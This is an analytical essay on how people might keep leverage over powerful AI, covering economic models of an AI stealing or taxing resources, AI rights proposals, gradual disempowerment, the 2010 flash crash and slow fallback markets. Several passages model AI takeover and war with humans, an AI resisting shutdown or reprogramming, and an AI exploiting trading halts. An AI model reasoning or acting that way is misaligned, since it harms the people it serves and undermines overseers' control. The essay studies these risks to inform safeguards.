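Customers can cancel their subscriptions if an AI company mistreats them. Thompson argues that a similar threat to leave would often restrain an AI powerful enough to take what it wants. He uses the model mentioned earlier, in which a superintelligent AI wants zinc that belongs to people. The AI doesn't care about human welfare and gets its zinc in whatever way involves the smallest loss to itself. Thompson starts with an AI that people can punish and then removes their defenses one at a time.

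### Punishing the AI or fleeing from it

A government that is still strong enough to punish the AI could fine it, limit its electricity or cut off its internet access. The AI will take this threat seriously only if punishing it costs people less than putting up with the theft. Suppose the AI could steal zinc, which would do $100 million of harm. If recovering the zinc and punishing the AI would cost people $60 million, they would do it, so the AI buys the zinc instead, but if it would cost them $150 million, they wouldn't, so the AI steals it.

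Now suppose the AI is too strong to punish, but equally strong rivals control other areas. People can't stop the local AI from stealing, but they can move their production to a rival that takes less. Each year, the local AI can either take everything or skim, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. It gains *S* by taking everything once, or *T* each year by skimming. After people have fled, it can still take *s* each year. A gain next year is worth *d* times as much to it as the same gain now, where *d* is its patience, a number between 0 and 1.

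Skimming forever is worth *T*/(1 − *d*). Taking everything, then whatever remains each year, is worth *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). The AI therefore holds back if

*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right side is the extra gain from taking everything now. The left side is larger when the AI is more patient and when it loses more by driving people away.

Suppose *S* is 10 and *T* is 6, and people who can't flee keep producing as much as before, even though the AI takes everything they produce.

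| Share of production that leaves | What the AI can still take each year (*s*) | Patience needed for it to hold back |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | at least 0.5 |
| 50% | 5 | at least 0.8 |
| 30% | 7 | it never holds back |

With a patience of 0.9, the AI gets 60 in total by skimming. Taking everything would bring it only 28 if 80% of production were then withdrawn, but 73 if 30% were withdrawn.

The last row falls outside Thompson's model, which assumes that skimming brings in more each year than the AI could take after people flee (*T* > *s*). That assumption guarantees that a patient enough AI will hold back. In this example, it requires that more than 40% of production be able to leave. Thompson also treats humanity as a single player that flees together, but a real AI might skim from people who could move and take everything from those who couldn't.

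Fleeing to a rival AI also helps only if the rival takes less. In simulations, trading algorithms have learned to hold back from competing with each other without communicating, and powerful AIs might likewise avoid competing for people. Even when the threat to leave works, the AI still steals the zinc, though less of it, because stealing a little is still more profitable than buying.

### People with nowhere to go

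If the AI has no rivals, people cannot leave. Taking all their zinc would still lower the AI's future gains, because people have less reason to produce zinc they expect to lose. The same inequality applies, with *T* now standing for a yearly tax and *s* for what the AI can take once people have cut production. Thompson borrows this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure dictator has an interest in the prosperity of the people he taxes. The AI might commit to a fixed tax rate, because people who trusted it would produce more.

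This result sets a low standard for restraint. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery and expects a patient AI to give enslaved people food, healthcare and education if doing so raised their output.

Thompson expects a superintelligent AI to be patient because it has no natural lifespan and can be backed up. But an AI that expects its owner to replace it may not be patient. If it expects a 30% chance each year of being permanently shut down, its patience can't be higher than 0.7. At that level, it would take everything in the example where half of production leaves.

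In Thompson's last case, the AI gets only one chance to deal with people, so it has no future income from them to protect. It will steal any zinc they have produced for sale. People therefore produce only enough for themselves, and an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. It gains nothing by stealing the zinc they then produce for it, because it has already paid for it. Thompson adapted this case from the economist Peter Leeson's work on bandits in west central Africa before colonial rule.

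Write *E* for the AI's payoff from trade and *I* for its payoff from ignoring people and doing something else. Because it has to wait for delivery, trade is worth only *dE* to it when it pays. It therefore pays in advance if

*d* ≥ *I*/*E*

If trade is worth 6 and ignoring people is worth 3, a patience of 0.5 is enough for the AI to pay. If ignoring people is worth 5.4, the AI needs a patience of 0.9. If ignoring people is worth more than 6, the AI never pays.

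Thompson calls this the bleakest case, but people do better in it than under the monopolist. A patient AI pays them the full price and an impatient one leaves them alone, while the monopolist always takes something. People do better because they now choose how much to produce before the AI acts. The model also leaves out forced labor, which would make people's refusal to produce much less effective.

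Both results depend on people having something that the AI can't get as cheaply elsewhere. If its own machines could mine zinc for almost the same cost, it would gain little by trading with people instead of ignoring them, and even a very patient AI would have little reason to hold back or pay. Thompson also considers an AI that needs nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for example through pollution, and suggests that they might bribe it to stop, though it is hard to see what they could offer.

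### Migrant workers who gained the right to change jobs

A change in the law in the United Arab Emirates shows how much the ability to leave can help a weaker party when the stronger one still needs it. Migrants make up 96% of the country's private workforce. Migrants whose contracts had ended used to need their employer's written permission to take a job with another firm. Without it, they had to renew the contract or leave the country for at least six months. The government removed this requirement in January 2011.

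Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2015), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, combined government contract records with monthly pay data from a payroll company serving thousands of firms. Standard contracts lasted three years, so workers whose contracts expired soon after the reform had signed them before anyone was seriously discussing it. Naidu and colleagues could therefore compare how pay changed when contracts ended before the reform with how it changed when they ended afterward.

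Before the reform, pay didn't rise when a contract ended. Afterward, it rose by about 11% within three months, and workers don't seem to have worked longer hours. Some workers left the country and dropped out of the pay data, which could have distorted the result, but even under very unfavorable assumptions about them, pay still rose by 3%.

Few workers used their new freedom to change employers. The chance of doing so at the end of a contract roughly doubled, but that was a rise of only about 2 percentage points. About 97% of the sample stayed with the same employer, and their pay rose by nearly as much as pay across the whole sample. The threat of leaving therefore seems to have been enough to raise pay. Naidu and colleagues use a model of the labor market to estimate that workers had been getting 56% of the value their work added, and that the reform raised this to as much as 73%.

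The reform may have hurt people who had not yet arrived, because firms that kept more of their existing workers needed fewer new ones. Firms with an unusually large share of contracts expiring after the reform hired about 2% fewer new migrants and paid them about 3% less. The evidence for these effects is weaker, and the effect on pay was not statistically significant in some smaller samples. The published version of the study, *Monopsony Power in Migrant Labor Markets* (Naidu, Nyarko and Wang, 2016), also reports that demand for new migrants and their pay both fell.

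The workers got this protection from a government that could set rules for their employers. They also had skills that other firms in the country wanted. If machines could have done the same work for less, the right to change jobs would probably not have raised the workers' pay.

### What people could sell to a more capable AI

Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate, and estimates what such trade might be worth. A colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar. For perhaps $5 a day, the colony could clean the floor of a small cafeteria, while a human cleaner costs about $35 an hour. Even a creature with no useful skills could agree to move out of the way, which would save the stronger party the trouble of killing it. Grace adds that AI may become very powerful before it can do everything people do, which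 would leave people with some useful work for a while.

Being able to communicate doesn't guarantee trade, though. People can communicate with dogs and horses well enough to train them, but they own these animals and don't pay them wages.

Thompson's reason for expecting an AI to value human work is comparative advantage. Even an AI that mined zinc better than people could gain by leaving the mining to them and using its computing power for something more valuable. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, explains the principle with two imaginary countries:

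| | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Time to make 10 hot dogs | 6 hours | 10 hours |
| Time to make 15 buns | 4 hours | 10 hours |
| Work needed for 30 of each without trade | 26 hours | 50 hours |
| Work needed for 30 of each with trade | 25 hours | 45 hours |

Freedonia is better than Sylvania at making both hot dogs and buns, but each country saves time if Freedonia makes extra buns and trades 30 of them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs.

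Yudkowsky objects that this calculation assumes both sides survive. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of their hay. Europeans could have gained by trading peacefully with Native Americans, but they could gain more by taking their land.

Suppose a person's work is worth $20 a day to an AI, but the AI could make $50 a day from the land and energy that keep the person alive. Comparative advantage implies that the AI may do better by hiring the person than by having nothing to do with them, but it would do better still by taking the land and energy.

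Yudkowsky also argues against the hope that a superintelligent AI would spare people because it would give up so little by doing so. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but Arnault won't give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. Someone could try to sell him a cookie for that price, but he would buy it only if he wanted it that much and couldn't get one for less elsewhere.

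Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the outcome depends on what the AI is short of. They compare the AI to a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still gains by paying a slower accountant $300, because she can earn $500 in that half hour. An AI short of computer chips could similarly pay people to maintain its servers and use its chips for more valuable work. People don't need chips to live, so keeping them alive doesn't use any up.

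An AI short of energy has the opposite incentive. People need energy to live, and the AI could do their work with less of it, so the AI would do better to take the energy and let them starve. Salib and Goldstein point out that a very capable AI might end its energy shortage by inventing fusion power, and chips might then be the limit again. Even then, the AI would have a reason to keep people only if they were a better choice than simple machines that need few chips.

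Yudkowsky is right that comparative advantage alone doesn't guarantee anyone a living. An AI would also need a reason not to take what people need to survive, such as the losses it would suffer in a fight or a legal system it couldn't ignore.

### Losing leverage without a takeover

People could lose their leverage even if no AI threatened them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. About 60% of American national income goes to workers. Governments need people to pay taxes, work and serve as soldiers, and this has encouraged them to provide schools and extend political rights.

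Strikes and boycotts also depend on companies needing people's labor and spending. A strike does little harm to an employer that can replace the strikers with AI. A boycott is weaker if people have lost their wages and account for less of a company's sales. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to citizens who pay almost none. Companies and officials may want to keep relying on people, but Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose out to competitors that don't.

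In Thompson's model, automation raises *s*, what the stronger party can still get after people withdraw. In the earlier example, raising *s* from 2 to 7 removes any reason for the stronger party to hold back, although nobody has become greedier or less patient. People might get little warning. In one simplified scenario from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first, then collapse before machines have taken over every task.

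*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stopped while employers and governments still needed people, people would keep some of this leverage. The criticism is more reason to consider when progress might stop, but it doesn't show that people would keep their leverage if progress continued.

Another answer is that people would still own property. Retired people already live on savings and investments, and everyone else could live on income from land, businesses or shares in AI companies. An AI that needed someone's land would have to offer a price the owner would accept.

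This would protect people who own enough to live on, for as long as governments enforce their rights. Many people own very little and would depend on public support or others' generosity. Owners' share of wealth could also shrink over time. Suppose people and AIs each start with half of all wealth, and people's wealth grows by 5% a year while the AIs' grows by 10%. People would own about 28% of the total after 20 years and 9% after 50. By then they would be more than 11 times as rich as at the start, but AIs could still outbid them for scarce land and energy. People could avoid falling behind by investing in the same businesses as the AIs, if they were allowed to.

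The security of property also depends on the government that protects it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments would have less reason to serve people they no longer needed. If they are right, governments would also have less reason to defend those people's property against richer AIs.

### Voluntary exchange and the orangutans

The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book on cooperation and technology, takes a more hopeful view. It proposes a world of many AIs, people and institutions that can get things from one another only by consent. An AI that wanted more resources would have to offer something in return. As long as each AI was a small part of this world, it would need the others and have an interest in keeping the rules. The chapter acknowledges that this could break down if one AI grew nearly as large as everyone else combined.

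One objection is that voluntary exchange has worked well for humans but not for orangutans. No single person or company rules the world, and people trade under rules that protect their property, but they still cut down the orangutans' forests. Orangutans can do things that humans can't, but they can't sell those abilities or go to court over a forest. A balance of power among AIs might similarly protect the AIs but not people. The Foresight Institute itself warns that AIs might be able to prove to one another how they will behave, and so make binding agreements that people can't match.

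The chapter attributes people's cruelty to animals to the lack of a system of voluntary dealings between species, and argues that people can set one up with the AIs they build. This is an advantage orangutans lacked, since they had no say in how humans developed or what laws humans made. But the system would have to last after the AIs no longer needed people, and it would have to deal with bad bargains that people don't notice.

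### Giving AI systems something to lose

Salib and Goldstein want the law to create such a system by letting human-level AIs make contracts, own property and sue people who harm them. At present, an AI can't keep anything it earns, and its owner can delete it. An AI whose goals differ from its owner's would expect to be shut down or reprogrammed, so it would have little to lose by fighting back.

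One model treats the conflict between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma. If the two sides leave each other alone, each gets a payoff of 3,000. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing, so both have reason to attack. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court able to enforce it.

However, courts can enforce small contracts, such as an AI's agreement to design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 each could get by attacking. Each side then has a reason not to attack.

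Salib and Goldstein leave out impatience and suggest that including it would generally just increase the number of trades needed. That isn't always true. If each trade is worth only *d* times as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth at most 3/(1 − *d*), which is less than 5,000 unless *d* is at least 0.9994. An AI that traded once a day would need to value a gain next year at at least about 80% of the same gain today. One that made thousands of trades a day could be much less patient.

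The legal rights also don't rule out war. If either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack first. Salib and Goldstein think granting the rights would help by showing AIs that humans intend to cooperate.

Salib and Goldstein think a simple promise not to shut AIs down would be less reliable than contracts, because it would benefit AIs but leave humans worse off, and humans might later take it back. Contracts benefit both sides, so both have a reason to continue. Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade makes violence between people less likely. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious conflict. But in these cases each side had something to sell, and neither was vastly more capable than the other.

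Property rights could also make AIs more dangerous by letting them buy weapons, computing power or political influence. Salib and Goldstein would therefore protect an AI's contracts and property only if the AI didn't use its wealth to increase its ability to harm people. They also oppose giving AIs a right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

They accept that their proposal would fail if people had nothing left to offer, or if an AI could defeat them while losing almost nothing. They expect both points to be a long way off, because an AI would have to be extremely powerful to face no real risk or loss in a war. But avoiding war doesn't guarantee people good terms. Suppose a war would destroy 2% of the world's resources and the AI had a 95% chance of winning the rest. It could expect to get about 93% by fighting, so it would have no reason to accept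 a peaceful deal that left people with more than about 7%.

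## What mass withdrawal would cost

A threat to leave does the least harm when nobody has to carry it out, as with most of the migrant workers in the Emirates. When many people do leave, they lose whatever they gained from the exchange, and they can also hurt people who had no say in the decision.

Many withdrawals do little harm, such as when a speculator stops trading or a person ignores an advertisement for a persuasive chatbot. They do more harm when the people who leave were supplying something that others relied on, such as offers to buy shares or the time to read a job application.

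### The afternoon the buyers left

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. Indexes that had already lost over 4% that day fell another 5% to 6% in minutes, then rebounded almost as fast. Two federal regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated together. Their report traces the crash to one very large sale and to buyers leaving the market, according to the edited summary in MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

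At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500 share index. The company set its selling program to aim for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It sold the contracts in 20 minutes, though it had once taken more than five hours to sell that many.

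High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts but soon began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded over 27,000 contracts and ended up holding only about 200 more than before. This raised trading volume without adding any lasting buyers, and the higher volume made the program sell faster.

*Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an SEC adviser who worked on the inquiry, describes how standing offers to buy fell from about 100,000 contracts in the morning to fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, 15,000 by 2:40 and about 1,000 a few minutes later. The exchange then halted trading for five seconds, and the price steadied and began to recover.

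The trouble had already spread to individual shares. Many dealers' systems had paused automatically because prices were moving so fast, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. Some firms came back with worse prices or smaller offers, and a significant number left the market completely. For some shares, the only remaining offers were placeholders that dealers post because a rule requires them to always quote a price. As a result, some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000.

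Each firm had a good reason to stop. Berman reports that traders couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or caused by a data error. They couldn't trade safely on bad data, and they weren't sure they wanted to trade if the prices were real. But when so many firms stopped at once, even well-known shares had no buyers. Procter & Gamble was down 23% at one point, and Berman notes that buyers across the whole market couldn't come up with $25 million for it at that price. The shares were down 36% before they recovered.

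The people selling at that moment bore the cost. Many small investors had stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell if a share falls below a chosen price, so their shares sold automatically near the bottom. The exchanges later canceled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from their earlier level, but a sale of Procter & Gamble at a 23% discount still stood. The stock rose by more than 25% over the next five minutes, so someone who sold $10,000 worth could have received over $12,500 by waiting. Investors who did nothing all day were down about 3% at the close, like the indexes.

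The firms that left avoided the risk of trading on bad data, and at worst missed a bargain. The harm to a forced seller was much larger than the ordinary cost of dealing with faster traders. High-speed races cost investors an estimated 50 cents per $10,000 traded, so an investor would have to trade $50 million of shares to lose $2,500.

The flash crash is better evidence of what happens when the traders who normally buy as prices fall all stop at once than of what would happen if ordinary investors left gradually. No superhuman AI took part, and the firms that left were professionals who returned within minutes. If ordinary investors left over several years, the main effect might just be higher trading costs for those who stayed.

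### Prices that people cannot explain

Brunnermeier argues that AI traders could make people less likely to buy when prices fall, because buyers need some idea of what caused the fall. Suppose a share drops from $50 to $40. If it dropped because someone had to sell in a hurry, the price will return to $50, but if the company is in trouble, the share is worth only $30. An investor who is 80% sure that it was a hurried sale expects to gain $6 by buying. An investor who thinks the two explanations are equally likely expects to gain nothing and has no reason to take the risk.

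In 2010, the firms regained their confidence once they checked their data. If AI traders moved the price for reasons no person could reconstruct, checking the data might not help. Even an investor who was right about the share's value could lose money, because the price might fall further before it recovered. Brunnermeier expects that investors who can't wait long for a recovery will buy less when prices fall and will sometimes sell along with everyone else, making the fall worse.

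Other AIs might replace human buyers. A program that could distinguish a hurried sale from real bad news would make a large profit by buying at a 23% discount. But the automated traders of 2010 did not fill this role. According to Berman, 17 high-frequency firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the dollar volume in shares that day, and they sold as prices fell, roughly in line with the rest of the market. The high-frequency traders in the E-Mini market rarely held more than 3,000 or 4,000 contracts in total, so they could absorb only a small part of a sale of 75,000. A better forecaster that had more money and could hold its positions longer could absorb much more, although it might charge a high price if it had no competitors.

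A long absence could also make it harder to return. Brunnermeier compares this to satellite navigation, which has made printed maps harder to find and left people worse at finding their way without it. Similarly, as people switch to digital payments, the machines, depots and transport that supply cash shrink, and nobody can rebuild them during an emergency. During the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, card payments failed and people could pay only in cash.

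In these examples, people lost the alternative because they relied on a new technology. Someone who refuses to use satellite navigation keeps the ability to read a map. Withdrawal can preserve a skill in the same way if people keep doing the task without AI, but they will lose practice if they leave the task to AI. If human traders abandoned a market for ten years, they might be unable to take over when the AI traders failed.

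Even experienced people can struggle to take over from automated systems. During the flash crash, some firms went back to trading by hand, but order volume had risen almost tenfold, so they could keep up with only some of the stocks they usually traded.

### Channels that close to honest people

People who stop listening to unwanted messages also miss messages they would have welcomed. The response rate for the Pew Research Center's telephone polls of Americans, for example, fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018. In 2020, about eight in ten Americans told Pew that they generally don't answer their cellphones when an unknown number calls. Pew suspected that automated sales calls contributed to the decline in responses. Nearly all of that decline came before AI could hold a convincing conversation by phone.

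To get 1,000 interviews, a pollster needs to try about 2,800 people at a 36% response rate and about 16,700 at 6%. The pollster and its clients pay for the extra calls, and everyone who relies on the poll may get a less accurate picture of the public. Pew found that its telephone polls still measured party loyalties well but exaggerated how many people volunteer in their communities, because volunteers are also more willing to answer surveys.

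Ignoring the call is still sensible for the person receiving it. It takes no effort and avoids scams, and a caller with something important to say can leave a message. Each person loses little by not answering, but pollsters can't make up for it when almost nobody answers.

Software projects face a similar problem when strangers report faults. In January 2026, curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, announced that it would stop paying people who found security flaws. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, blamed a flood of worthless reports, many written with AI. The project still accepted reports without paying for them.

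Suppose each report takes two hours to check. If one in five describes a real flaw, the developers spend 10 hours for each flaw they find. If only one in 50 does, they spend 100 hours, and a small team might do better to look for flaws itself. Ending the rewards gives people less reason to send invented reports, but it also stops paying honest researchers. Users of the program lose too if a researcher who would have found a serious flaw works on something else.

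### The cap on scientific papers

arXiv, a free website where scientists share papers before journals have reviewed them, tried to ration its attention instead. On October 1, 2026, it limited each person to two submissions a month in every field. Before AI, it was easy to tell how many papers a person could reasonably produce, and volunteer moderators restricted people who went far beyond that, explains Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, the site's announcement. AI has made that limit uncertain, so the site introduced the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation.

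The site received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers. Submissions in the site's main artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold over the same two years, according to Wen Le (闻乐, 2026) in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Some papers were thin, and others were slices of a single project that could have made one good paper.

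Total submissions kept rising after the preprint server capped how many papers each author could submit. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports about 42,000 new papers in October, more than September's record. One month is too short to judge the policy, and the total might have grown even more without it. But a limit on each person can't control the total if more people start submitting.

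The limit also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors. The astronomy and physics blog telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will get around it by having different members submit. Ten scientists who write everything together could submit 20 papers a month, compared with two for a scientist working alone. A rejected paper also counts toward the limit, which makes it riskier to submit an unusual paper that the moderators might refuse.

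Delay is a fairly small harm for most researchers. Few people finish more than two good papers a month, and those who do can wait or post the third one elsewhere. If the cap saves volunteers from reading thousands of poor papers, the delay may be justified. There is little sign of that yet in the October total, but the cap already inconveniences prolific researchers who work alone.

### Good applicants who no longer stand out

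Mass withdrawal can also lead to worse matches between people. Before AI, employers could learn something about an applicant from a cover letter written for a particular job, even if the letter contained little information. Economists call such a letter a signal, because writing it took effort and able applicants found the effort more worthwhile. If a machine can write the letter in seconds, employers have less reason to consider it.

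Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied this change on Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. Their data covered about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, from January 2021 to July 2024, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers.

They used a language model to rate how well each proposal fitted the job, from 0 to 18. The rating gave double weight to signs that the applicant had read the posting and understood the task. An applicant who copied almost all of a proposal from an earlier one got no credit for those signs.

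Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a proposal that scored one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $26. In applications from late March 2024 onward, an increase of one standard deviation was worth about $15. Scores also varied more by then, so the value of each extra point had fallen by about two-thirds.

Effort was also no longer a sign of quality. In the earlier period, workers who spent longer on an application usually sent a better-fitting proposal and, if hired, were more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Freelancer.com added its own AI writing tool in April 2023, and among proposals written with it, the ones that took the least time tended to fit the job best.

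The average number of applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, and the share that employers seem to have considered fell by about 14 percentage points. Other things changed over these years, including the jobs people wanted done, so we can't tell from the raw data how much the loss of the signal mattered by itself.

Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before AI and estimated each worker's ability. They then simulated the same market without informative proposals, so employers could judge workers only by their bids, ratings and other visible details.

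| Result of removing the signal | Change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of workers in the top fifth by ability | −19% |
| Hiring of workers in the bottom fifth | +14% |
| Average wage | −5% |
| Share of jobs that employers filled | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain from the market | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | less than +1% |

When employers can't see which workers are more able, they give more weight to price, so able workers, who tend to charge more, are hired less often. Ratings and other visible details don't solve this problem because they explain only about 3% of the differences in ability. Yet an employer would pay about $97 more for a worker at the 80th percentile of ability than for one at the 20th.

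Employers end up about as well off as before because lower wages make up for hiring less able workers. They therefore have little reason of their own to repair the channel workers use to show their ability. Able people who charge more lose out, especially newcomers who have no other way to show what they can do.

The simulation removes the signal from proposals completely, but real proposals still had some value in 2024. Employers who ignored them all would save reading time but lose the remaining information. The total loss was only about 1% of what everyone gained from the market, probably because these were small coding jobs with many applicants. A bad match could do much more harm in a hospital or a school.

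### Less trust in a known AI

People may also stay in an exchange but cooperate less. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five simple games in pairs for money. ChatGPT could make one player's decisions, but that player still received the winnings. The other player made one set of decisions in case their partner was deciding and another in case ChatGPT was.

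| Decision | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts the partner with money | 74% | 62% |
| Cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperates in a game where this pays only if both do | 76% | 70% |
| Picks the most popular answer when both must choose the same one | 69% | 60% |

People also offered less when dividing money and returned less to a partner who had trusted them. An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), estimated that this behavior lowered the average expected payoff by 6%. The loss ranged from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in a game where one player proposes how to split money and the other can reject the offer.

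This happened only when people knew that ChatGPT was making the decision. When they couldn't tell whether they faced a person or ChatGPT, they cooperated about as much as they did with a person, even though they expected others to use ChatGPT.

The result gives people who use AI a reason to hide it. In the experiment, players handed 38% of their decisions to ChatGPT when the other player would know and 41% when the other player wouldn't. The difference is small, but secrecy makes it harder for people to notice when they are dealing with a stronger party.

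Both players lose when they fail to cooperate, including the person whose decisions ChatGPT was making. Whether caution is worth this loss depends on what the AI would do. A customer who refused to trust the cheating AI experts described earlier would have been better off, but a person who refuses to cooperate with an honest AI loses the benefit of the deal. The games were brief, with small sums at stake, and people may learn to trust an AI that has treated them well for years.

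### A smaller share of the future

People who withdraw from economic competition with AI may avoid being cheated but lose influence as others grow richer. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in a discussion of *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019). The assumption is that a group of people could match any strategy that an AI with the wrong goals and similar resources could use to gain influence over the long-term future. By doing so, people who began with 99% of the world's resources could keep about 99% of the influence. People who withdraw stop copying the AI's strategy, so the AI's share of influence grows.

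The size of the effect depends on how many people withdraw. Let *a* be the AI's starting share of resources and *w* the share of human resources that people withdraw. If active resources become *G* times as large and withdrawn resources stay the same, the AI ends up with

*aG* / {*aG* + (1 − *a*)[(1 − *w*)*G* + *w*]}

Suppose the AI starts with 1% of resources, people start with 99%, and active resources grow by 10% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration. After 50 years, active resources would be about 117 times as large.

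| Human resources withdrawn | AI's share after 50 years | Share of people who stayed active | Share of people who withdrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 99% | none |
| Half | 2% | 97% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 9% | 85% | 7% |
| All | 54% | none | 46% |

If the people who hold half of human resources withdraw, the AI gains very little. Nearly all of the influence they lose goes to other people, and their share of influence falls from 49.5% to less than 1%. They are no poorer than before, but they have little say in what happens next. The AI gains a majority only if almost everyone withdraws.

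The people most worried about AI may be the first to withdraw, much as the most demanding parents were the first to leave Hirschman's declining school. Less cautious people would then own most of what remains active.

The result is sensitive to the growth rates. If active resources grew by 5% a year instead of 10%, the AI would have about 10% of all resources after everyone withdrew, instead of 54%. If active resources still grew by 10%, but the people who withdrew traded with one another and their resources grew by 3% a year, the AI would have about 21%. The example assumes that the AI's resources grow just as quickly without people. If the AI needed human workers or customers, their withdrawal would slow its growth.

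Christiano was more worried that people would hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seemed like a good idea. In this example, if people gave the AI half of what they owned, its share would immediately jump from 1% to 50.5%. If they withdrew the same amount instead, the AI's share would be 2% after 50 years. For someone who can't tell which AIs to trust, doing nothing is therefore much safer than trusting the wrong one.

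Wei Dai, replying to Christiano, doubted that people could keep up even if they tried. An AI's strategy might be too subtle for them to understand and copy, and other AIs could exploit their mistakes. If active human resources grew by 8% a year and the AI's by 10%, the AI's share of resources would reach about 2.5% after 50 years even if nobody withdrew. Staying active would then still be far better for people than everyone withdrawing, but they would lose some of their share.

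People would lose much less from a temporary withdrawal. If everyone withdrew for five years while the AI's resources kept growing by 10% a year, its share would rise from 1% to 1.6%. It would stay at 1.6% if people then came back and their resources grew as fast as the AI's, which would require them to have kept the skills and institutions that let them compete.

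## Separate venues, fallbacks and rights that keep withdrawal possible

People can withdraw to an alternative only if someone has kept it running. Brunnermeier proposes a second financial market beside the one that AI traders dominate. It would be slow and handle only simple orders. People who couldn't keep up with AI would trade there instead of giving up trading, and everyone could fall back on it if AI trading failed.

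### A slow market beside a fast one

A household selling shares to pay for a new roof would send a plain order to the slow market and wait, while firms that post and cancel offers within fractions of a second would stay in the fast one. Brunnermeier describes the slow market partly by its speed and partly as the "non-AI segment", but a speed limit is easier to enforce than a ban on AI. An exchange can limit speed by processing every order slowly, whereas a ban would require it to know whether a person or an AI had decided on each order.

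A single market is normally cheaper because it brings all buyers and sellers together. Brunnermeier would accept higher costs in normal times to stop a crash from spreading, and compares separate markets to the watertight compartments of a ship. Blockworks' *AI could make markets unintelligible* compares them to a spare trading floor that an investment bank kept in South London, where a few employees went once a year to check that the old computers still worked. Unlike that trading floor, which needed only equipment, a spare market needs people who trade there regularly.

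In the earlier illustration, 10% of arriving traders were informed and the fast market's half-spread settled at about 6.5 cents. Suppose the slow market keeps out all informed traders, so its dealers need no spread, but it costs $50 a day to run and covers this with a fee on each trade. The fee would be 5 cents with 1,000 trades a day and 10 cents with 500, so the slow market needs about 770 trades a day to match the fast market. Below that number, the first people to move would be worse off than those who stayed, much like the first parents to leave a messaging app.

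If more than about 35% of the uninformed traders moved to the slow market, informed traders' share of the fast market would exceed the 14.6% limit. The fast market would then close unless enough captive traders remained, and the AI traders would have a strong reason to follow everyone else into the slow one.

### Halts and off switches

Exchanges already pause trading when prices move too far, and a five-second halt helped steady the E-Mini market in 2010. Brunnermeier considers such halts useful because they give people time to work out what happened and slower buyers time to arrive. But a more capable AI could exploit a known rule. If trading stops when prices have fallen 7%, people who need cash that day may rush to sell when prices are down 6%, which pushes them down to 7%. An AI that expected this could sell early and buy the shares back cheaply. It could also cause a halt to keep its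 rivals from trading.

An off switch for AI trading could do more damage. A program that has just bought $10 million of shares may be about to sell $10 million of futures to protect its owner against a fall. If a regulator stops it between the two trades, the owner bears the whole risk and loses $500,000 if the shares fall 5%. The owner may then get a margin call and have to sell just after the programs that usually buy have stopped trading. Brunnermeier calls the switch an illusion once society depends on AI trading, because human traders couldn't replace the programs.

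A slow market would make the regulator's threat to switch off AI trading more believable. Suppose letting a crash continue would cost $10 billion, and switching off AI trading with no fallback would cost $30 billion. The regulator would leave it on. If a working slow market reduced the cost of switching off to $6 billion, the regulator could use the switch. Brunnermeier suggests that the regulator could temporarily let essential trades move from the fast market to the slow one.

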